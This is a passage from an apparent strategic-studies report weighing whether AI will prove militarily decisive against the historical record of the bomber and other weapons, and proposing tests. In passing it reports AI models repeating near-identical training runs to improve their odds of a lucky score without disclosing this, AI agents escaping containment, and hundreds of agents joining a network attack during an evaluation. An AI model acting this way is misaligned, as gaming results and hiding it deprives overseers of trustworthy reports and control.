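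Another gap in oversight is that fast-track programmes, which the Pentagon uses more and more, fall outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid some tests. By May 2026 the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its work.

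The office did issue its legally required *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026. But that August, lawmakers protested that it had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). A separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

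Hegseth's cuts to the test office leave fewer people who can discover that an AI weapon does not work, just as the Pentagon is trying to buy many more. The RAF left itself in a similar position by not setting up a bombing trials unit until 1940. Nothing suggests that Hegseth made the cuts to protect a belief about AI. The office tests ships, missiles and aircraft of every kind, and slow testing can be a real obstacle, as it was for the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter.

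The parallel is strong, with the important difference that criticism became public much sooner in the American case. An agency of Congress published its criticism of the cuts thirteen months after Hegseth ordered them, and two lawmakers challenged the removal of the reports within weeks, whereas British readers could not see the Butt Report for twenty years.

### The same questions for sceptics

People who doubt that AI will be decisive also have interests. An officer who has spent a career flying crewed aircraft has reason to hope that AI will not replace them, just as admirals had reason to dismiss Mitchell. A scholar of nuclear deterrence has more to say about AI if deterrence survives it. Writers known for doubting AI would find it embarrassing to change their minds. Sceptics have much less money at stake than the AI industry does, but concern for reputation can bias judgement too. On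 interests, the parallel with past cases is therefore partial for sceptics, as it is for believers.

Sceptics can also restate their claims. Zweibelson accuses them of putting up a new barrier each time AI gets past the last one, and he cites a survey in which 41 per cent of experts said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. His complaint is partly fair, because a sceptic who says that each new achievement was never a sign of real intelligence is like an airman with a new excuse. But Zweibelson also describes sceptics as people in denial, which lets a reader dismiss their arguments without answering them. He concedes that delays and bottlenecks might prove them right.

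People arguing for the defender can also play Calvinball. If they answer every new threat from AGI by saying that someone will find a countermeasure, no threat can ever succeed. Fearon mostly avoids this. He names specific countermeasures, admits that he has no answer to AI that can control minds, and accepts that an attacker might gain an advantage while the defender is still adjusting.

The most common sceptical claim is that AI's effects will take longer than people expect. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a careful version of this claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would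 lead to superintelligence.

Their argument passes the first half of the test for legitimate excuses. Anyone can measure how quickly organisations adopt AI and change how they work, without waiting to see whether it transforms them. They also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, a claim that researchers could disprove by finding that the gap is shrinking. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces had integrated it into their capabilities, which is another condition outsiders could look for.

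The second half is harder for them, because "longer than people expect" has no end date and a sceptic can repeat it every year, as airmen promised victory next year. One uneventful year is also weaker evidence than sceptics may think, though believers cannot dismiss five in a row. Suppose a believer gives an 85 per cent chance that no state will gain a decisive lead next year, and a sceptic gives 99 per cent. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should give the believer a 46 per cent chance of being right after one uneventful year, since 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.99) is about 0.46. If both keep to the same yearly odds, five uneventful years would lower that to 32 per cent. The parallel with the airmen's restated claims is strong for sceptics who give no date or measure, but partial for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

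Secrecy does not protect the sceptics' beliefs as it protected the RAF's, because the sceptics are not the ones keeping the evidence secret. Most of them publish their reasoning and work from models that anyone can use. But those are not the strongest models, so a laboratory may already have passed the limits that sceptics see in today's public systems.

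## Is the bomber the right comparison for AI?

Writers compared believers in the bomber with believers in AI well before AI had much military use. In Airminded's *Douhet and the Singularity* (2013), the historian Brett Holman called Douhet and his fellow air prophets "military mini-singularitarians". The term refers to the singularity, a future point at which, according to writers such as Ray Kurzweil, technology and especially AI will change so fast that human life becomes almost unrecognisable.

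Holman borrowed the phrase "ahistorical historicism" from another historian, Thomas Hippler, to describe how both groups reason. They claim that everything has changed and the past is no guide, yet they extrapolate from the past to predict what is coming. In a 1937 book, the air prophet Frank Morison spent three-quarters of the pages on the bombing of London and Paris two decades earlier, then argued that those raids gave only a hint of the next war. Kurzweil, as Holman reads him, extends trends in computer speed and human lifespan until they lead to uploaded minds and immortality.

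Morison expected bombers to approach London at 250 miles an hour or more. At that speed, a formation sighted over Beachy Head on the south coast at 11 o'clock would reach the centre of the city at about 11.13. The speed was roughly right for the German bombers of 1940, but Morison neglected the defender's technology. Within a couple of years of his forecast, Beachy Head had a radar station, which helped British fighters intercept such formations on their way to London.

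Holman concluded that, if the past is any guide, the singularitarians are "just as likely to be right" as the air prophets. That is also an extrapolation, from one group of prophets to another. Any forecast about something new has to start from something old, so the fact that a forecast relies on extrapolation does not show that it is wrong.

### Examples chosen for how they ended

A sceptic has an obvious reason to compare AI with the bomber, which disappointed, and a believer has the same kind of reason to choose the atomic bomb. Each could find a suitable example whether weapons expected to be decisive usually succeed or usually fail, so neither example is much evidence of how often they succeed.

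Someone who doesn't know how often supposedly decisive weapons succeed, and thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, should give the next one a one in two chance of success. If they pick a past weapon at random and find that it failed, the chance for the next falls to one in three. After ten such failures in a row, it falls to one in twelve. But if a critic searched for a failure and showed it to them, they should stay at one in two, because the critic would have found one anyway.

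Looking at many weapons helps more than looking at the bomber alone. In *War-Winning Weapons* (1990), the historian George Raudzens reviewed weapons that other historians had credited with winning battles and wars. He found little firm evidence for most of these claims, though they may still be true, because few people had tried to measure what the weapon itself contributed. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) gives one reason why such claims survive: military historians can slip into explaining events by technology without noticing. Like the bomber, Raudzens's weapons were not chosen at random, but they leaned towards those with a reputation for success, so the weak evidence for them is more troubling for believers in decisive weapons than the bomber's failure is.

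The American military analyst Trevor Dupuy also doubted that technology alone had decided success on the battlefield. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018), he thought the hydrogen bomb might be the only exception. Believers in superintelligence can accept his rule and still predict that superintelligence will be a second exception.

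### The American nuclear monopoly

Few people deny that nuclear weapons changed war. *Technology and War* (1997) credits them with the dramatic fall in war casualties in the second half of the twentieth century, although *The Winning Weapon?* argues that Hiroshima played almost no role in Japan's surrender. Yet the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not turn that lead into domination. In September 1945 its secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that if the stalling continued he would "pull an atomic bomb out" of his hip pocket. The Soviet Union then tightened its control of Eastern Europe and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

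One explanation is that the Americans could not have carried out the threat. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), an article in a student journal, calls their nuclear capability a "paper tiger". In 1947 Strategic Air Command had only 22 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. A war plan from that year assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities and assumed a stock of at least 100, about twice what existed in June 1948. The planners did not know how many bombs there were, because the civilian agency that held them kept the figures secret even from most senior officers. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to some targets. Many of the 4,000 Soviet industrial targets the Air Force had listed were out of date or impossible to find. The Soviet army could also have replied by overrunning much of Western Europe, where it had an enormous advantage in numbers.

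Another explanation is restraint. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that several senior figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States, including General Orvil Anderson and Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had fought over the bombing survey's conclusions on Japan. But the idea went against an American ideal of never striking first, and nobody could agree on what would justify it. It never became official policy, and President Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College after he recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview.

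American officers also had reason to doubt that an atomic offensive would win. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. These explanations overlap, because Truman's caution helped to cause the shortage of aircraft. He kept the military budget under about $15 billion partly because he feared that rearming would provoke a war.

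Nobody can know what Truman would have done with several hundred bombs and the means to deliver them. By the time the United States had such a force, in the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had bombs too. The American monopoly shows that a four-year lead, even in a revolutionary weapon, can run out while the leader is still building its arsenal. It offers less guidance about an AI that could disarm a nuclear rival, because the United States had no comparable capability in 1948.

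Believers can also point out that every atomic bomb needed uranium or plutonium from enormous plants, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model onto as many computers as it has. A lead in AI might therefore become usable much sooner, at least for weapons that need no factories.

### Electricity and the death ray

AI has far more uses than a bomber or a bomb. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and changes the technologies around it. They find that electricity transformed armed forces through the combined effect of searchlights, telephones, wireless sets and better ways of aiming guns. It also made factories more productive, so they produced more weapons of every kind.

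All this took decades. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but radar, which uses them, did not have a large effect until the Second World War. Submarines had a narrower use and spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

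Predictions about electric warfare were more dramatic. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as outdated as the bow and arrow. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy things. He thought it unlikely and was working on using them for detection instead. The search for a death ray, which did not exist, contributed to the development of radar, the defence that Morison had overlooked.

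A slow change can still leave one side far behind. Before 1914 Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, but it had no leading electrical companies of its own and too few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians could not encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI will favour states with broad industries and many competent engineers over those with a few brilliant researchers. They think its full military effects might not come until the 2050s if AI follows the timetable of electricity.

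That date now looks late, given how heavily the American military relied on AI over Iran. But militaries can use a technology long before it has its full effect. Navies first used radio in war in 1904, but most armed forces needed much longer to organise themselves around it. Steckler's examples of slow American programmes fit this pattern. Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising from one case, and note some evidence that new general-purpose technologies are taking less time to raise productivity. AI could shorten the delay further by helping to integrate itself into existing systems, which electricity could not do.

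### When disbelief was the mistake

Bradley Fiske, a naval officer with more than 130 inventions, did as much as anyone to bring electricity into the US Navy, yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Ding and Dafoe trace the delay largely to senior officers, who feared that radio would let people on land interfere with a captain's authority at sea. Self-interest sustained the officers' doubts about radio, much as it sustained the RAF's belief in the bomber.

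People both underestimated and overestimated the submarine. Shortly before the First World War, Admiral Lord Fisher predicted that German submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. Churchill, then in charge of the navy, replied that no civilised power would do this. In April 1917, German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. But the German naval staff had promised that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The submarines roughly achieved that rate over the five months, but Britain did not make peace. It began to sail its merchant ships in protected convoys, and the campaign helped to bring the United States into the war against Germany.

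Some naval officers doubted for even longer that aircraft could sink a modern battleship at sea. One of them, Admiral Sir Tom Phillips, took the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* into the South China Sea without fighter cover. Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December 1941, and Phillips and more than 800 others died. Mitchell had been right that aircraft could sink such ships, though he was wrong about what bombers could do to a country.

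The doubters in these cases wrongly thought that radio, submarines or aircraft would matter little. The early nuclear planners came closer to a different mistake, which was to doubt that a new weapon could win a war alone. Gentile finds that they saw the atomic bomb as a better weapon for the kind of campaign they had just fought, not as a revolutionary one. Their first targets against the Soviet Union included oil and ball-bearing plants, as in Germany.

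### How well have people predicted AI?

Early AI researchers often promised too much. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Some recent forecasts were also too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and four had missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both websites have the selection problem, since the Archive lists only failed or still open predictions and the Ledger picks the most prominent ones.

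A fairer test compares forecasts that many people made about the same question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews eighteen months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd also includes his own forecasts, which were higher than most but still too low.

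| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
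| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In December 2024 the AI researchers made the forecast in the last row, and they were wrong by almost three decades on a question in their own field. In November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and a computer verified the proof (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

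Specialists in forecasting AI made the same error on a smaller scale. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative, as a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though that was a rough measurement with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Some of the boldest forecasters instead expected progress to be faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent.

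In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) remembers sceptics of twenty years ago naming the signs that would make them worry, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He observes that these things have now happened and, like Zweibelson, complains that many people respond by naming a new sign. Sceptics who expected AI to stall have been wrong more often than believers, at least recently. But the large surprises have been about what AI can do. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected it to have little effect on economic output or employment by now.

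### From capability to victory

Bombers also improved fast. The American B-29, in service by 1944, could carry about 28 times the bomb load of the Farman F.50 of 1918, or fly more than 3,000 miles with a smaller load. Someone who predicted this improvement in 1918 could still have been wrong about whether bombing would make a government surrender.

Naval weapons show the same gap between capability and victory. Gray (2001), in *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, notes that warships could hit targets about 10 miles away in 1910 and about 1,200 miles away in 1960, when they carried the Polaris missile. He doubts that navies had become much more powerful, because their rivals had missiles too and because aircraft and land-based missiles could do the same work. AI's record on mathematics and programming is therefore strong evidence for the first steps of the argument for a decisive advantage, but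 much weaker evidence for the steps about weapons and nuclear deterrence.

The largest difference between AI and the bomber is that AI can help to improve itself. A bomber could not design a better bomber or speed up research on radar or submarines. AI may speed up work on all of these. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. They all expect that at some point in 2027, unless it deliberately slowed down, a company would rather keep the AIs doing its research than its human researchers.

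A speed-up of 1.7 would turn a six-month lead into about ten months of ordinary progress over a rival without such help. That is far from decisive, and Anthropic's main rivals do have such help. But the factor may rise, and no earlier weapon had a mechanism like this. A sceptic who relies on the history of the bomber needs a separate reason to think the acceleration will stop or rivals will share in it.

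The argument that AI will be militarily decisive might also fail at a different step from the argument for the bomber, so knowing where the bomber argument failed does not tell us where the AI argument might. The weakest claim in the bomber argument was that frightened civilians would force their government to give in. The AI argument does not need that claim, but it does have to show that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, which Douhet never had to consider.

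In the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*, the historian Matthew Dallek draws too strong a conclusion from the history of air power, that no single technology is likely to prove decisive in future wars. He also points out that many of the early fantasies about bombing came true in the Second World War, which is a reason to be careful with that conclusion. One failed precedent can disprove a general claim, such as that experts who are right about a technology will also be right about how it changes war. But it cannot establish that such experts are always wrong, or what the odds are for the next technology.

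## What would test the belief that AI will be decisive?

History cannot supply those odds, so they have to come from evidence about AI itself. The clearest evidence that the belief is right would be one state using AI to disarm another, but by then the loser could no longer act on it. No single event could prove the belief wrong, because a believer can explain each uneventful year by saying that AI is not yet good enough. The practical approach is to test the steps of the argument separately, using measurements for which believers and doubters expect different results.

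### How much AI research can AI do?

People who believe AI will be decisive expect it to take over most AI research within a few years and speed that research up many times over. People who doubt this expect AI to remain an assistant that helps less as experiments and human judgement become the bottleneck.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that the doubters can cite. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score, and neither model's write-up made this clear. GPT-6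 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper during training, still could not match the human method.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Believers can cite METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The estimate rests partly on a combined index of benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies'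 models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
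2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But the second step depends heavily on how much labour matters. If labour counted for 60 per cent and experiments for 40, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 4.6 times the labour instead of 6.25. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

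The results from Epoch and METR are compatible, because an AI that cannot finish a research project alone can still multiply the output of people who choose the projects and discard the bad results. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in late November 2026, describes a division of labour in which agents write code and run experiments while people still set priorities. So AI has sped up research but has not taken it over. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

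### Can rivals keep up?

If the argument for a decisive lead is right, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival should grow as AI takes over more research. Doubters expect the gap to stay at a few months or shrink, because rivals get similar tools and copy what works.

So far this measurement supports the doubters. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that on Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17 per cent in 2023 and by 2.7 per cent in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. A gap in scores is hard to convert into time, but *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on Pimpale's blog, puts the American lead at about seven months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and also some months behind.

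METR's figure provides another check, because a company that worked at 1.9 times the old pace for a year would gain almost eleven months of ordinary progress on a rival still at the old pace. Yet several companies were within months of one another in late 2026. Either the others sped up too, or the index overstates Anthropic's gain, or much of the gain is in models that outsiders cannot see.

Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing of the AI gap between America and China to distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student's owner needs only the teacher's outputs, not its software. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford model that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison understates the cost of copying, because the $600 covered only the last step, in which the Stanford team took Llama and trained it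 further on answers from an OpenAI model.

Distillation also works only if outsiders can query the model being copied. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not copy it this way, and public leaderboards could show a narrow gap while the real one widened. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of new models for a period before their release, which would deliberately create a small gap of this kind. Measuring the lead properly would require comparing unreleased models in both countries.

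### Networks, submarines and factories

One test for cyberattack is whether attackers with the newest model can disable a well-defended network whose owners have a model six months older. People who believe AI will be decisive expect the attackers to keep winning even after the defenders learn from each attempt, while doubters expect the defenders to catch up and isolated networks to hold out longest.

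Most public evidence concerns single break-ins. According to METR's investigation, some 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. AI agents can evidently attack a real network in large groups. But a company that shares software is a much easier target than a nuclear command system, and one intrusion cannot show whether attackers are gaining on defenders. Cotra thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is much bigger news than the attack.

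The post on Pimpale's blog argues that a disarming strike would be most likely to succeed in peacetime and without warning. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so the hardest task is to find the few submarines at sea. The best test would be to measure what share of its own submarines a navy can find in exercises while their crews try to hide. People who believe AI will be decisive expect that share to approach 100 per cent and stay there after crews change their tactics. Those who doubt it expect each new sensor to work for a while and then lose much of its value.

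Navies keep such results secret, so the public has no current figure, but outsiders can watch for indirect signs. A government that thought its submarines were exposed would probably keep more of them at sea, or start sending its land-based launchers out of their garrisons in peacetime.

The figures for missile defence are public. According to the post, the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Suppose 30 Chinese warheads survived a first strike. The Americans could fire two interceptors at 14 of them and one at each of the other 16. On average, about ten warheads would get through (14 × 0.45² + 16 × 0.45), even if the defenders could tell real warheads from decoys.

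By the post's estimate, a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. The estimate depends on how long a new weapon takes to go from design to service. Believers expect AI to shorten the whole process, while doubters expect it to shorten only the design work. Recent American drone programmes give mixed evidence. Replicator fell far short of its target, while LUCAS arrived quickly but was a copy of an existing drone. A fair test would compare original designs of similar complexity and measure the time until military units had them in large numbers.

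### Which result should change minds most?

A result is most informative when the two sides give it very different odds. The odds in this table and the likelihood ratios calculated from them are rough guesses for the next five years. They are meant to show how a ranking works.

| Result | Chance if the belief is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
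| A navy finds nearly all its own hidden submarines, even after crews adapt | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 |
| The leader's advantage over foreign rivals grows beyond two years | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Attackers keep disabling isolated networks whose defenders have slightly older AI | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| An original weapon goes from design to large-scale service within a year | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
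| AI does most AI research, at five times the old pace | 70% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.5 |

A fair judge who starts out 20 per cent sure that AI will be decisive would become 71 per cent sure after the submarine result, but only 30 per cent sure after the research result. Fearon and many other critics already assume AGI, so AI that does research would not surprise them. They would be much more surprised if submarines could no longer hide.

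The order changes when the results are ranked by how much their absence would lower the judge's confidence. Five years without a breakthrough in finding submarines would lower it only from 20 to 15 per cent, because most believers do not expect one so soon. If AI still could not do most AI research by then, the judge's confidence would fall to 11 per cent, because the rest of the argument depends on that step. The judge should not just multiply the ratios together, because one very large advance in AI would make all five results more likely.

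Researchers therefore have their best measurements on the question most relevant to whether the argument's starting premise holds. The public has very little evidence on the questions about weapons, over which the argument's supporters and scholars of nuclear deterrence disagree.

### Who could do the testing?

Butt had raw data and did not work for the people he was checking. METR's investigators had nearly the same access and independence at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, conducting about fifteen interviews and using internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

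Anthropic's own reporting shows why raw data is useful. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from a doubling than it may have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

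The arrangement also has limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal, whereas readers of British communiqués in 1941 were not told what had been left out. Access also depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their strongest internal models earlier in the year, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but any of them could refuse next time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. Tests of weapons would need investigators with similar access to the armed forces, and the Pentagon has just halved the office best placed to provide such investigators.

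Recording predictions takes far fewer resources. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because Greenblatt gave a number, everyone can see how much METR's estimate surprised him. FutureSearch has published a forecast of about a 30 per cent chance that, by late 2027, a company will report crossing a threshold for automated research. The outcome depends on what the company chooses to report, so forecasting a measurement made by outsiders would be a better test.

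Armed forces could do the same before a campaign. Planners would write down what they expect the bombing to make the enemy do, by what date and with what probability, and deposit the forecast with auditors. The auditors could then score it by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. An officer who gave a 90 per cent chance that the enemy would accept terms by December would score 0.81 if the enemy refused, and one who gave 30 per cent would score 0.09. One forecast proves little, but a service whose planners scored badly in many campaigns would find it hard to attribute the failures to circumstances such as bad weather.

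Opponents can also design a test together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a first step with *When AI Builds AI* (2026). It brought together experts who disagreed about how far AI could automate its own development, then set out their assumptions and the evidence that might settle the dispute. To test whether AI can find submarines, believers could direct the search and doubters the hiding, with an agreed limit on how much newer the searchers' AI could be than the hiders'.

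Such tests have to happen soon, because some of them stop working as AI improves. METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but later found that the trial had become unreliable because developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

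Governments may also keep the results of military tests secret. A government that learned it could find every enemy submarine would have strong reasons to keep quiet, as would one that learned its own submarines could be found. If governments published only reassuring results, rivals would learn to treat silence as a warning.

### The cost of being wrong

Governments will act on what they believe about AI before the tests are finished. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, distinguishes what a technology can do from what leaders think it can do. A disarming strike may be technically impossible, but a government that thinks its rival is about to achieve one may still attack first. Brundage warns in the same collection that such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first".

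Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on an AI project. It can protect the project by hiding it, hardening it or making it easy to rebuild. It can threaten retaliation. Or it can reassure the rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing the technology. Threats are least effective against sabotage and cyberattack, because the victim may never be sure who was responsible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

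*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last. An exercise is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but these results fit Mueller's point that beliefs about AI can drive a crisis regardless of what AI can do.

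*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show how the size of the expected prize affects the decision to race. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of a catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than 0.5. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each should accelerate whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither did.

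The payoffs below assume that B is 20 and x is 0.3.

| Prize for the first (A) | Shared cost (c) | Each gets if both are careful | A lone racer gets | Each gets if both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | Race |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | Be careful, if the rival will be |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 24 | 20 | Be careful, if the rival will be |

Suppose the prize is worth 40 but both governments believe it is worth 100, and the shared cost is 10. They will race, and each will get 20 instead of the 30 it could have had. Tests of whether AI is decisive are in effect attempts to measure A − B, so they could prevent this mistake. But even if both governments knew the true prize, in the last two rows a country should still race if it expects its rival to, so each needs a way to verify what the other is doing. The model also assumes that both governments see the risks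 and rewards alike, which is not true in Mueller's most dangerous case.

Wrongly dismissing the belief could be just as harmful. A state might ignore a rival's progress until its own submarines were exposed, and then need years to build new defences. It might get little warning, since an attacker could disguise its preparations. The post on Pimpale's blog suggests that weapons in orbit could pass for a data centre in space.

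Neither danger justifies every response. If a disarming strike would do a country 100 times as much harm as the precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a strike is above 1 per cent. Someone who doubts that AI will be decisive can still accept this reasoning. A preventive war would be a certain disaster, fought to avoid one that might never happen.

### Riding it out

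Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy meant to work whether or not AI proves decisive. They think an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, would itself endanger the United States. Under their plan, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce, without trying to win the race or slow AI down. The plan is modeled on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as their forces became better able to survive an attack.

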